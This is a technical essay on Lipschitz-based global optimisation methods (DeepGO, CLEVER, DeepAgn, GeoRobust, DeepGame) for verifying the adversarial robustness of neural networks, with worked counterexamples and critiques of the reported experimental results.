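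Piyavskii and Shubert designed the basic algorithm in 1972. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (Bouttier, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2020) proves that if the value at a point differs from the optimum by Δ, all later points are more than Δ/K away from that point. The search therefore evaluates few points in regions where the function is far from its optimum.

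### Several inputs at once

With several inputs, the upside-down Vs become cones. Bouttier and colleagues warn that finding the next point to evaluate can then take time exponential in the number of inputs. DeepGO instead nests one-dimensional searches inside each other. For two inputs,

min over x_1 and x_2 of w(x_1, x_2) = min over x_1 of φ(x_1), where φ(x_1) = min over x_2 of w(x_1, x_2).

The outer search treats φ as a function of x_1 alone. Each time it needs a value of φ, an inner search finds the best x_2 for that x_1. The same K works for both searches, because minimising over x_2 can't make the function steeper in x_1. *Convergence conditions and numerical comparison of global optimization methods* (Grishagin, Israfilov and Sergeyev, 2018) studies this scheme alongside one that uses a space-filling curve to turn a region with many dimensions into a single line.

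The error in the inner search's value of φ raises or lowers the teeth of the outer search by the same amount. If each search has a tolerance of ε, the errors of n levels add up to at most nε.

The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each one-dimensional search takes 10 evaluations, two inputs take 100, eight take 100 million, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image take 10^784. DeepGO saves some work by keeping all unfinished searches open and always continuing the most promising one, but the growth is still exponential.

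Bouttier and colleagues analyse the direct version with cones and show that the number of evaluations also depends on the function's shape. In the worst case, it grows like (1/ε)^n. If the function falls linearly from its maximum, like a cone, it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, although the constant in their bound is still exponential in n. The bound gains another factor exponential in n if K is even slightly larger than the true Lipschitz constant.

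A larger network can slow DeepGO down, although Ruan and colleagues say that its performance does not depend on network size. The number of neurons does not directly affect how many evaluations the search needs, but each evaluation takes longer on a larger network, and K may be larger too. Their proof that the problem is NP-complete fails. It translates a 3-SAT formula into a network whose output is supposed to be unable to reach 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable, but setting every input to 0 makes the output 0 for any formula. The hardness proofs described earlier do not depend on this one.

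### Speed on networks with two inputs

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues measured how long DeepGO, Reluplex and SHERLOCK took to compute the output ranges of six networks. Each network had two inputs, both between 0 and 10, and one output. They used repeated Reluplex queries to narrow down the range, while SHERLOCK alternates gradient search with mixed-integer programming.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
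|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timed out | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timed out | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timed out | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timed out | 15.1 s |

DeepGO was 36 times faster than SHERLOCK on average, but most of that difference comes from the last two networks. It was only about twice as fast on the first four. The comparison is also indirect, because Ruan and colleagues took the SHERLOCK and Reluplex times from the paper that introduced SHERLOCK, whose experiments ran on a 23-core workstation. They ran DeepGO on a laptop and trained their own networks with the same data. Using the slower laptop put DeepGO at a disadvantage, but differences between the trained networks could favour either side.

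Two inputs are also the easiest case for a nested search. The table shows that DeepGO scales well with the number of neurons, but it doesn't show how DeepGO scales with the number of inputs.

### Eight pixels of an MNIST image

The second experiment used seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers, trained on MNIST digits reduced to 14×14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues picked 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, which they call features, and let each pixel in a group take any value from black to white. This made 560 combinations of network, image and feature.

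The shallowest network classified one image of a 0 with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO computed that this confidence would range from 74.36% to 99.98% as the eight pixels of one feature varied. The confidences of all classes add up to 100%, so no other class could exceed 25.64%, and the network would still classify the image as a 0. Ruan and colleagues describe the feature as guaranteed to be safe.

Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the error ε covers. Ruan and colleagues set it to 0.05. If this is the total error, the confidence in class 0 is at least 69% and the feature is safe. If it is the tolerance of each one-dimensional search, the errors from eight levels could add up to 0.4. The confidence might then fall to 34%, which is too low to rule out another class.

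The guarantee also covers only one choice of eight pixels, while an L0 ball of radius 8 around the same image includes all of the roughly 47 trillion possible choices. These experiments computed output ranges rather than maximum safe radii, which a later tool, DeepAgn, searches for.

None of the seven networks was safe for every image and feature. On an image of a 9, with another feature varying, two networks were safe and five could be made to classify it as an 8. One safe network's confidence never fell below 94.2%, while the deepest network's fell to 1.8%. The three shallowest networks were among the less safe overall, and the sixth was the safest. Ruan and colleagues conclude that networks with well-chosen layers are safer than those with very few or very many. However, seven networks are too few to separate the effect of depth from other differences in design and training.

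They also rank networks by the width of the confidence range, and count a narrower range as more robust. This ranking can place a less safe network higher. A confidence that varies between 60% and 100% is safe, while one between 40% and 50% may not be, although its range is only a quarter as wide.

### When K is only an estimate

DeepGO's bounds hold if K is a true Lipschitz constant. Too large a K slows the search, so Ruan and colleagues offer an alternative that estimates K from the points evaluated so far. It multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring points by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant, so the search still converges.

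That argument assumes that the search goes on until its points fill the whole interval, but a low estimate can make it stop long before then. Consider the function

w(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − 20|x − 0.3|)

on the interval from 0 to 1. It equals 1 everywhere except in a narrow dip between 0.25 and 0.35, where it falls to −1. The search first evaluates both ends and gets 1 each time. The slope between them is 0, so K is 0 whatever η is. The lower and upper bounds are then both 1, and the search stops with a minimum of 1. If w were a margin, DeepGO would have declared an unsafe set safe.

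The true constant is 40. With K = 40, the first lower bound is −19, so the search continues. If it breaks ties from left to right, its 12th evaluation, at 0.3125, falls in the dip and gives −0.5.

Lera and Sergeyev (2013), in *Acceleration of univariate global optimization algorithms working with Lipschitz functions*, estimate K in a similar way but never let it fall below a small positive number. A small floor would not help DeepGO in the example. If it made K equal to 0.05, the lower bound would be 0.975, and the search would still stop at a tolerance of 0.05. Lera and Sergeyev's algorithms stop when the next interval to be split is narrow enough, not when the bounds are close. On this function, they would keep halving the widest interval and find the dip if the required width were below 0.125, but they could still miss a narrower dip. Lera and Sergeyev prove that the search converges to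 the global minimum if, from some step on, the estimate for the interval containing the minimum is at least the true constant there. This condition cannot be confirmed from the sampled values.

Bouttier and colleagues point out that, without some prior knowledge of how steep a function can be, no sampling algorithm can stop by itself and guarantee its accuracy. An algorithm that stops by itself must stop on a flat function after finitely many evaluations. Adding a narrow spike between the evaluated points changes none of the values it measured, so it stops after the same evaluations and gives the wrong answer.

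According to the notes that accompany Ruan and colleagues' code, the program sets K before the search for networks with two inputs, but estimates K during the search for the MNIST networks. Because this K is an estimate, the range from 74.36% to 99.98% is unproven, even if the total error is only 0.05. The low confidences at the unsafe end are more reliable, because any image DeepGO finds that the network misclassifies is an adversarial example whatever K is.

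### CLEVER and the limits of sampling gradients

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes CLEVER, a robustness score that also relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant. CLEVER uses the same g/L bound as GeoCert, where g is the margin over a wrong class and L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin within distance R of the input. The score is the smallest g/L over all wrong classes, capped at R. It is a certified lower bound only if no L is underestimated.

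The local constant L is the largest size of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. (For L2 distance, size means the gradient's Euclidean length; for L-infinity distance, it means the sum of the absolute values of its components.) CLEVER estimates this maximum in four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball, compute the gradient at each, and keep the largest size.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
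3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of three families of distributions that the maximum of many random samples can approach, and it has a finite upper end.
4. Use the upper end of the fitted distribution as L.

Extrapolating to the upper end allows for gradients somewhat larger than any in the sample. Weng and colleagues found that the distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images. But a good fit to the sampled gradients gives no information about a steep region that the samples missed. If such a region fills one ten-millionth of the ball, all 512,000 samples will miss it about 95% of the time. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so the points within half the ball's radius of the image fill only 1/2^784 of the ball's volume, and in practice the samples never include them.

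The reported scores include several that cannot be lower bounds. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini–Wagner attack and with an older method that estimates L from slopes between pairs of points. These are the average L2 distances when the target was the most likely wrong class:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER | Slopes between points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.504 | 0.987 | 7.921 |
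| MNIST, convolutional with bounded ReLUs | 1.404 | 1.583 | 23.548 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.128 | 1.383 | 7.853 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.188 | 0.123 | 2.195 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.262 | 0.599 | 4.949 |

A true lower bound cannot exceed the attack's distance, but CLEVER's average does in three of the five rows, and on the last network it is more than twice the attack's distance. On Inception-v3, a large network for classifying photographs, the L2 score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class, while the L-infinity score did not exceed it for any image.

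The older slope method did far worse. In many dimensions, the slope between two random points is usually much smaller than the steepest slope, so the method underestimates L and overestimates the radius. DeepGO also estimates K from slopes, but it varies only one input at a time, so fewer points can cover the range.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a bound is not necessarily a valid bound. His counterexample rounds each pixel to one of a fixed number of levels by putting a staircase function in front of an ordinary network. With 255 steps, this barely changes the image. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, even if it was fragile before.

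CLEVER is only meant for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which have one. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a random point is to land on one. He also pointed out that computer rounding can turn small gradients into zeros, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is for developers who can see the whole network. A developer who knows that the network rounds its input can skip that step when computing gradients, assuming that rounding barely changes the input. They tested this on 100 photographs and a 121-layer network. Reducing each colour to three bits lowered the average score for the most likely wrong class from 0.142 to 0.102, and compressing the images as JPEGs lowered it to 0.115. Both scores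 were below the attack's average distance of 0.206, and the rounding no longer made the network appear more robust.

This answers the staircase example but not the general objection. The developer has to know that something is hiding the gradients, and Goodfellow was concerned about silent failures because this may not be obvious. The corrected score also describes a network without the rounding. In the real network, a tiny change can push a pixel across a rounding threshold and make the output jump, so the distance to the nearest adversarial example may be quite different. Weng and colleagues derived another score for smooth networks from second derivatives, but they estimate the largest second derivative by sampling too.

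DeepGO's estimate and CLEVER's can fail in different cases. The dip in the earlier example fills a tenth of the interval, so CLEVER's 1,024 random gradients would almost certainly include its slope of 40. The staircase makes the gradients uninformative, but it hardly affects the slope between two points many steps apart.

### Proved Lipschitz constants

A proved K removes the gap in DeepGO's guarantee. The simplest way to get one is to multiply the layers' Lipschitz constants, which *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls the trivial bound. For the one-input network and Euclidean distance, the two layers have constants √2 and √104 and ReLU has constant 1, so the product is about 14.4, while the true constant is 10. The product is exact only if the direction the first layer stretches most is also the one the second layer stretches most, and in deep networks the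 overestimate can grow with every layer.

Ruan and colleagues derive constants for individual layers, but their softmax formula is wrong. It uses the layer's inputs where the derivative depends on its outputs, so the constant is too small for inputs near zero. A correct calculation can use the fact that every partial derivative of softmax is at most 1/4 in absolute value.

Treating all the layers together gives tighter bounds. LipSDP does this with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix built from the weights must have no negative eigenvalues. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), LipSDP often gives tight bounds, but its matrix grows with the depth of the network. The more recent ECLipsE works through the layers one at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds were nearly as tight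 in tests. Exact methods, such as mixed-integer programs and branch and bound, take exponential time.

These bounds usually cover all possible inputs, but DeepGO only needs a bound for the box it is searching. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes proved bounds for a limited region. It uses the range of slopes that each activation function can have there, and narrowing these ranges never makes the bound worse. For example, when the one-input network's input is between −0.1 and 0.25, the second ReLU is always off, and the steepest slope is 2 instead of 10.

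A tight Lipschitz constant matters more when several inputs vary. The spacing argument bounds the number of evaluations in each one-dimensional search by a quantity proportional to K, so using K = 14.4 instead of 10 could mean 44% more evaluations. With eight nested searches, the total could be about 18.5 times as high.

A Lipschitz bound can also certify a radius without any search. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) bounds how fast the margin between each pair of classes can change, and then needs only the network's output for the given input. The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The checker verifies that the program certifies an output only if no input within the stated distance changes the answer. Such a radius can fall far short of the maximum safe radius, as the earlier figure of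 0.08 for the one-input network shows. Training can narrow that gap by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does.

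## DeepAgn: safe radii for networks seen only from outside

DeepGO computes the range of a network's outputs on one box of inputs. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) finds a maximum safe radius by repeating that calculation on boxes of different sizes. Its tool, DeepAgn, needs only the network's confidence in each class, not its weights or layers, so it can examine feedforward networks, recurrent networks and mixtures of the two. *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* (Xu, Ruan and Huang, 2020) had already reduced computing the maximum safe radius to computing Lipschitz quantities, also without restricting the network's structure.

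### From two output ranges to a radius

Like Reluplex, DeepAgn runs a separate search for each wrong class, called the target class. For a given radius, it uses DeepGO's sawtooth search to find the lowest confidence in the original class and the highest confidence in the target class over the box of inputs within that radius. If the first number is larger than the second, the network can't assign any input in the box to the target class. A binary search then finds the radius at which the two numbers are equal. DeepAgn reports this as the maximum safe radius, and the input it finds there as the ground-truth adversarial example.

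Ranges that stay apart do show that the box is safe from the target class, provided that the Lipschitz constant K is large enough. But ranges that meet don't show that the network misclassifies anything, because the two extremes can occur at different inputs. To see this, we can split the margin of the one-input network into two scores, one for the original class c and one for a target class t:

f_c(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x + 0.1)

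f_t(x) = 10·ReLU(−x − 0.2)

| Radius | Lowest f_c | Highest f_t | Ranges | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | apart | 0.4 |
| 0.233 | 0.333 | 0.333 | meet | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | overlap | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | overlap | 0 |

The ranges meet at 0.233, although the true radius is 0.3, because they combine worst cases that can't occur together. The original class scores lowest at x = 0.233, where the target class scores 0. The target class scores highest at x = −0.233, where the original class scores 1. Neither input is an adversarial example. Plain interval arithmetic gave the same 0.233 earlier for the same reason.

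Softmax confidences remove this problem if there are only two classes, because the two confidences add up to 1, so the original class's is lowest exactly where the target's is highest. With three classes, the problem returns. Suppose the original class, the target and the third class have confidences of 45%, 15% and 40% at one input, and 52%, 47% and 1% at another. The original class has the highest confidence at both inputs, but the ranges overlap because its lowest confidence, 45%, is below the target's highest, 47%.

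The error is small when the remaining classes have little confidence. If their combined confidence never exceeds q, the original class leads the target by at most q at either extreme when the ranges first meet. In general, though, separate ranges give only a lower bound on the distance to the target class. One can easily check whether the bound is exact in a particular case by running the network on the input that DeepAgn returns and seeing whether the answer has changed.

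Searching for the smallest margin, f_c − f_t, avoids the problem because a margin of zero always occurs at a single input that the network misclassifies. DeepGO can run this search because it accepts any Lipschitz function of the outputs, and it needs one search per radius instead of two. Replacing f_t with the highest score among the wrong classes would also cover every target in the same search.

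### Recurrent networks as long feedforward networks

DeepGO's method needs a function whose slope has a limit. Ruan and colleagues had shown this for the usual feedforward layers, and Zhang and colleagues extend the result to recurrent networks. A simple recurrent network reads a sequence one frame at a time and updates an internal state h:

h_t = tanh(W·h_(t−1) + U·x_t + b)

The same weights W and U apply at every step, and the class scores come from the last state. If every sequence has the same length, we can replace the loop with one copy of this calculation per frame, which gives a feedforward network with a fixed number of layers.

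The only remaining difference from an ordinary feedforward network is that the second frame enters at the second copy, skipping the first layer. Zhang and colleagues add dummy nodes that carry it through the first layer unchanged, with a weight of 1 and the identity as the activation function. Later frames pass through more dummy nodes. Each layer then depends only on the one before it, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' constants.

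The same approach works for LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which use gates with values between 0 and 1 to control what they remember. Unrolling an LSTM produces layers that contain sigmoid and tanh functions, which are both Lipschitz continuous. The layers also multiply gates by other values. Multiplication is Lipschitz continuous as long as its factors are bounded, because the slope of a·b with respect to a is b. The gates are bounded by definition, and each memory value grows in magnitude by at most 1 per frame, so it stays bounded over a fixed number of frames. The unrolled layers are therefore Lipschitz continuous too.

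This proves that K exists, but K may be too large to use. In the simple network, the slope of tanh is at most 1, so each later step multiplies the first frame's effect on the last state by at most the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. If that factor is 1.5, the bound on the total growth is about 11 for seven frames and 4.8 billion for 56. DeepAgn therefore estimates K from the slopes it has measured, as DeepGO did for its MNIST networks, and its radii depend on that estimate. Recent methods, such as the one in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025), aim to prove bounds, but they need the network's weights, which DeepAgn is designed to work without.

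### The comparison with POPQORN

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepAgn with POPQORN (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), the first verifier to give certified lower bounds for recurrent networks. POPQORN encloses each activation function between two straight lines, or between two planes where an LSTM multiplies two quantities. Working backwards from the output, it combines these into bounds on each class's score that are linear in the input, and so easy to minimise or maximise over a ball. A binary search finds the largest radius at which the original class's lower bound is at least as high as the target class's upper bound.

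POPQORN therefore compares separate ranges too. It also loses precision at every activation, and these losses build up over a sequence. In Ko and colleagues' tests on plain recurrent networks with 64 units, the average certified L-infinity radius fell from 0.0219 with four frames to 0.0087 with 14 frames. The average distance found by a version of the CW attack rose from 0.296 to 0.327, so it went from about 14 times the certified radius to about 38 times.

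Zhang and colleagues' averages on MNIST appear below, beside the L-infinity averages that Ko and colleagues had published for networks of the same size:

| Network | DeepAgn | CW attack | POPQORN | CW attack, 2019 | POPQORN, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 7 frames, 64 units | 0.5227 | 0.8427 | 0.0198 | 0.2660 | 0.0131 |
| Plain, 4 frames, 32 units | 0.6189 | 0.8424 | 0.0182 | 0.2561 | 0.0190 |
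| LSTM, 4 frames, 32 units | 0.3223 | 0.6211 | 0.0081 | 0.2546 | 0.0202 |
| LSTM, 7 frames, 64 units | 0.4023 | 0.7126 | 0.0194 | not tested | not tested |

On the first network, DeepAgn's radius is 26 times POPQORN's. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepAgn is more accurate, but that follows only if both tools used the same distance measure and let the same pixels vary. Their tables don't give the distance measure or the pixels, and there are several reasons to think the pixels differed.

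DeepAgn's reported running times are between two and nine minutes, so it can have varied only a handful of pixels. If each one-dimensional search takes ten evaluations of a millisecond each, and the binary search computes two ranges at each of ten radii, four pixels would take 200 seconds and five would take over half an hour. POPQORN normally lets every pixel in every frame vary, as it did in Ko and colleagues' MNIST tests. Its averages in the comparison with DeepAgn are of the same order as in those tests, which suggests that every pixel varied here too.

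The attack distances support the same conclusion. A maximum safe radius can't be larger than the distance to an adversarial example found on the same network and image with the same pixels free to change. DeepAgn's average radii are larger than the 2019 attack distances in all three rows where both exist, and twice as large in the first. This is not conclusive, because the networks were trained separately and the images may have differed. But the attack in Zhang and colleagues' own tests also needed two to three times its 2019 distance, which would make sense if it could change only a few pixels. The most likely explanation is that POPQORN had to account for changes to the whole image and DeepAgn did not, in which case the factor of 26 doesn't measure precision.

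Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of frames, using 64 units throughout:

| Network | Frames | DeepAgn radius | DeepAgn time | POPQORN radius | POPQORN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.1336 | 254 s | 0.0328 | 1.3 s |
| Plain | 14 | 0.3248 | 228 s | 0.2344 | 12 s |
| Plain | 28 | 0.3551 | 285 s | no result | no result |
| Plain | 56 | 0.4369 | 314 s | no result | no result |
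| LSTM | 4 | 0.3195 | 251 s | 0.0004 | 308 s |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.3883 | 382 s | 0.0123 | 401 s |
| LSTM | 28 | 0.6469 | 512 s | 0.0296 | 532 s |
| LSTM | 56 | 0.6344 | 492 s | 0.0309 | 557 s |

DeepAgn's running time depends mainly on how many pixels vary, so sequences 14 times as long took only 24% longer to analyze on the plain networks and about twice as long on the LSTMs. DeepAgn was slightly faster than POPQORN on LSTMs, but it took nearly 200 times as long as POPQORN on the plain network with four frames.

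The POPQORN radii in these tests are hard to explain. On the plain network with 14 frames, the average is 27 times what Ko and colleagues had found for that size, while on the LSTM with four frames it is about 55 times smaller than theirs. On the same two networks, DeepAgn's radii range from 1.4 to 800 times POPQORN's. POPQORN was also no longer the strongest competitor, because *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) had introduced PROVER, which certified significantly larger radii on an LSTM image classifier.

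### Seven sound samples and six pixels

In two case studies, Zhang and colleagues do specify which inputs vary. The first uses a deep convolutional network that sorts one-second sound clips into 35 classes. Each clip is a list of 8,000 numbers, and DeepAgn varied seven of them, at every 1,000th position from 1,000 to 7,000. The binary search gave a radius of 0.1591, which Zhang and colleagues call the exact maximum safe radius.

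However, the paper also reports that the network is safe at radii of 0.1 and 0.2 and unsafe at 0.3. If these results are for the same clip, the maximum safe radius can't be 0.1591, because it must be at least 0.2. The smaller number could still be a valid lower bound, which is what separate ranges provide.

The second case study is a network that reads words in scanned documents. It combines convolutional and LSTM layers, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no other verifier that could handle it. DeepAgn varied six pixels in each of three images:

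| Change per pixel | Original letter | Competing letter | Word as misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.638 | K, 48.17% | L, 48.40% | IKEVIN |
| 0.0631 | R, 49.10% | B, 49.12% | CHEBPIN |
| 0.464 | L, 25.96% | I, 25.97% | JUIES |

(The first competing letter appears as L in the paper, although the misread word begins with I.)

In each image, the competing letter is just ahead, so the extremes of the two ranges did occur at practically the same input, and all three images are real adversarial examples. They also lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, because the two letters are nearly tied. Being on the boundary doesn't make them the nearest adversarial examples, just as the tie at x = 0.4 is not the nearest in the one-input network. The claim that nothing lies closer depends on K and requires a search over every letter in the word and every possible replacement, since a different misreading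 might need a smaller change.

Even with a perfect search, these examples would be the nearest only among images in which just the six chosen pixels change. Freeing more pixels never moves the nearest adversarial example further away, so the radius for six pixels is an upper bound on the radius for the whole image. The two radii can be very different. If a margin of 1 falls by 0.01 for each unit of change in each of 784 pixels, the L-infinity radius is about 0.13 when all the pixels can change. With only six free, each would have to change by about 16.7 to bring the margin to zero, which is impossible when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

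Restricting which inputs can change makes sense when we want to know about those inputs in particular. Ko and colleagues computed a separate bound for each word of a question, measuring changes in the list of numbers that represents the word. The three words with the smallest bounds included "name" in a question the network classified as asking about an entity, and "mountain" in one about a location. These bounds indicate which words the network's classification may be most sensitive to. Taking every 1,000th number in a sound clip does not pick out a meaningful unit like a word.

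Zhang and colleagues also tested how DeepAgn depends on K and on the number of pixels. With K = 0.1 it returned the wrong radius. Every value they tried from 1 upwards gave the correct radius, and larger values only made it slower. Too small a K tends to make the radius too large, because the search can miss the extremes, while comparing separate ranges tends to make it too small. Someone testing a new network would not know in advance how large K must be. Running time grew exponentially with the number of pixels, as expected from a nested search.

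### GeoRobust: searching over rotations instead of pixels

A search that can handle only a few dimensions suits geometric changes to an image. Rotating a photograph, for example, changes nearly every pixel, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this in its tool GeoRobust, which looks for the worst combination of rotation, scaling, and horizontal and vertical shift. The search has four dimensions, whatever the size of the image or the network.

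Each pixel of the transformed image is a weighted average of up to four neighbouring pixels in the original, so its value changes continuously with the angle, the scale and the shifts. Wang and colleagues prove that the slope is bounded. For scaling, the slope is at most the image's width plus its height, which is 56 for an MNIST digit, so the bound allows a pixel to change by as much as 0.56 when the image grows by 1%. A ball of small pixel changes therefore describes small rotations and scalings poorly.

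GeoRobust minimises the margin itself, so a minimum of zero or less always comes with a transformation that changes the network's answer. It uses DIRECT, an optimisation method from 1993 that doesn't need a value for K:

1. Treat the allowed transformations as one box and evaluate the margin at its centre.
2. Divide the box into thirds along its longest sides and evaluate the margin at the new centres.
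3. For any given K, the margin in a box can't be lower than its value at the centre minus K times the distance to the edge. Select each box that would have the lowest such bound for at least one value of K.
4. Divide the selected boxes and repeat.

A small K favours boxes with low margins at the centre, and a large K favours big boxes that the search has barely explored. The search always selects at least one of the largest boxes, so it eventually reaches every part of the space. GeoRobust also selects some boxes that narrowly miss the criterion, because a graphics processor can evaluate many images in almost the same time as one.

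Wang and colleagues prove that after T rounds with n parameters, the lowest margin found exceeds the true minimum by less than K·(T + 1)^(−1/n). For n = 4, halving this bound takes about 16 times as many rounds. Their tests on large photographs stopped after at most 150 rounds, when the bound is still at least 0.285·K. Since K is unknown, that is not enough to prove an image safe.

To decide whether an image is safe, GeoRobust instead estimates a lower bound. It finds the box with the lowest margin at its centre, then subtracts from that margin the steepest slope seen so far times the distance to the edge. This is a true bound only if the box contains the minimum and the observed slope is steep enough, and neither is certain.

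The estimate can fail, as it does for the one-input network on the ball of radius 0.35. The first round evaluates the margin at 0, 0.233 and −0.233 and gets 0.8, 0.333 and 0.667. The steepest slope between these points is 2, and the lowest value is in the box from 0.117 to 0.35. The estimated lower bound is 0.333 − 2·0.117 = 0.1, so the ball appears safe, although the margin is −0.5 at x = −0.35. If the search divides one box per round, it will evaluate x = −0.311 two rounds later and find an adversarial example. The estimate becomes more reliable as the search continues, but it isn't a proof, whenever the search stops.

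In the tests, GeoRobust found the worst transformations efficiently. For rotation or scaling alone, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it used 244 evaluations on average, and its verified accuracy matched that of a grid search with 2,000 evaluations in all five settings. On a ResNet50 classifier of photographs, with all four parameters varying, both methods gave an accuracy of 46%. GeoRobust took 1,295 evaluations and 4.5 seconds per image, while the grid search took 100,000 evaluations and 251 seconds. The grid search isn't exact either, and for shifts alone it gave an accuracy of 59%, compared with GeoRobust's 57%.

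GeoRobust only queries the network, so Wang and colleagues could also test vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They compared 18 classifiers, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling by up to 10%, and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels in each direction. These are six of them:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Time per image |
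|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large BEiT (transformer) | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% | 10.5 s |
| BEiT (transformer) | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 4.9 s |
| Large ViT (transformer) | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% | 10.4 s |
| Swin (transformer) | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% | 5.4 s |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% | 5.8 s |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 4.8 s |

For Swin, the last two accuracies differ because the attack did not change the answer for about a fifth of the images, but their estimated bounds were too low to count them as verified. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust, but there are clear exceptions. For example, the smaller BEiT does better than a ViT with more than four times as many parameters. All these results are for fixed ranges of transformations. Finding the largest safe angle for an image would require a search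 over ranges, as in DeepAgn, and that angle would still not determine the distance in pixels to the nearest adversarial example.

### Control systems, sound bounds and object detectors

DeepAgn's unrolling also works for a network that controls a physical system, where each action affects the next input. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) applies it in DeepNNC, a tool that computes the states a system can reach from a range of starting states. Methods that pass an over-approximated set from one time step to the next add error at each step. According to *Robustness Verification on Learning-enabled Systems with Provable Guarantees* (Zhang, 2024), DeepNNC's error does not depend on how long the controller runs. The same thesis introduces Vood, a tool for testing detectors of unfamiliar inputs. For random noise, Vood estimates the Lipschitz constant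 with extreme value theory, the statistical approach behind CLEVER, so it too can underestimate the constant.

For geometric changes, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace the estimate with a proof in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. They sample transformed images to propose linear limits on each pixel's value, then use a Lipschitz branch-and-bound search to ensure the limits hold for every allowed transformation, so that a verifier can use them. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods.

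GeoRobust's developers moved towards testing instead. *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines ten systems that combine images from a car's cameras into a map of surrounding objects. The researchers searched for the most damaging geometric changes, colour shifts and motion blur with SimpleDIRECT, a version of DIRECT that prioritises boxes with steep observed slopes. The usual accuracy score jumps whenever a detected object stops matching a real one, so they minimised accuracy indirectly by maximising the distance between detected and real objects, up to a cut-off. The search reduced the precision of one detector, BEVDet, to zero, although it had held up well against random disturbances. They call the method an evaluation rather than a verification, and say the observed slopes approximate only a lower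 bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

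## DeepGame and L0 search: closing in from both sides

DeepAgn gives its answer only when its binary search ends. An anytime method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the maximum safe radius as it runs, so a user can stop it early and still have a range for the radius. Mixed-integer solvers work this way, but they need the network's weights. DeepGame, a tool by Wu and colleagues, is also an anytime method and needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant.

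### What can hide in a grid

DeepGame searches a grid of inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of the original input by a whole multiple of a step τ. Any bounded region contains finitely many grid points, so finding the distance R from the original input to the nearest misclassified grid point is a finite problem. That grid point is an adversarial example, so R is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, but a closer adversarial example may lie between grid points.

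A Lipschitz constant limits what can hide there. Each coordinate of an input is at most τ/2 from a grid value. With n coordinates, the nearest grid point is therefore at most a distance h away, where h is τ/2 for L-infinity distance, √n·τ/2 for L2 and n·τ/2 for L1. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K and exceeds K·h at a grid point, the network gives the same answer everywhere within h of that point. Wu and colleagues prove that if every grid point in the region passes this test, then

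R − h ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ R.

Without the test, the formula can give a wrong range. For the one-input network with τ = 0.25, the nearest misclassified grid points are at −0.5 and 0.5, so R is 0.5 and the formula puts the radius between 0.375 and 0.5, but the true radius is 0.3. The test would have caught this error, because the margin at −0.25 is 0.5 and the test requires more than 10 × 0.125 = 1.25.

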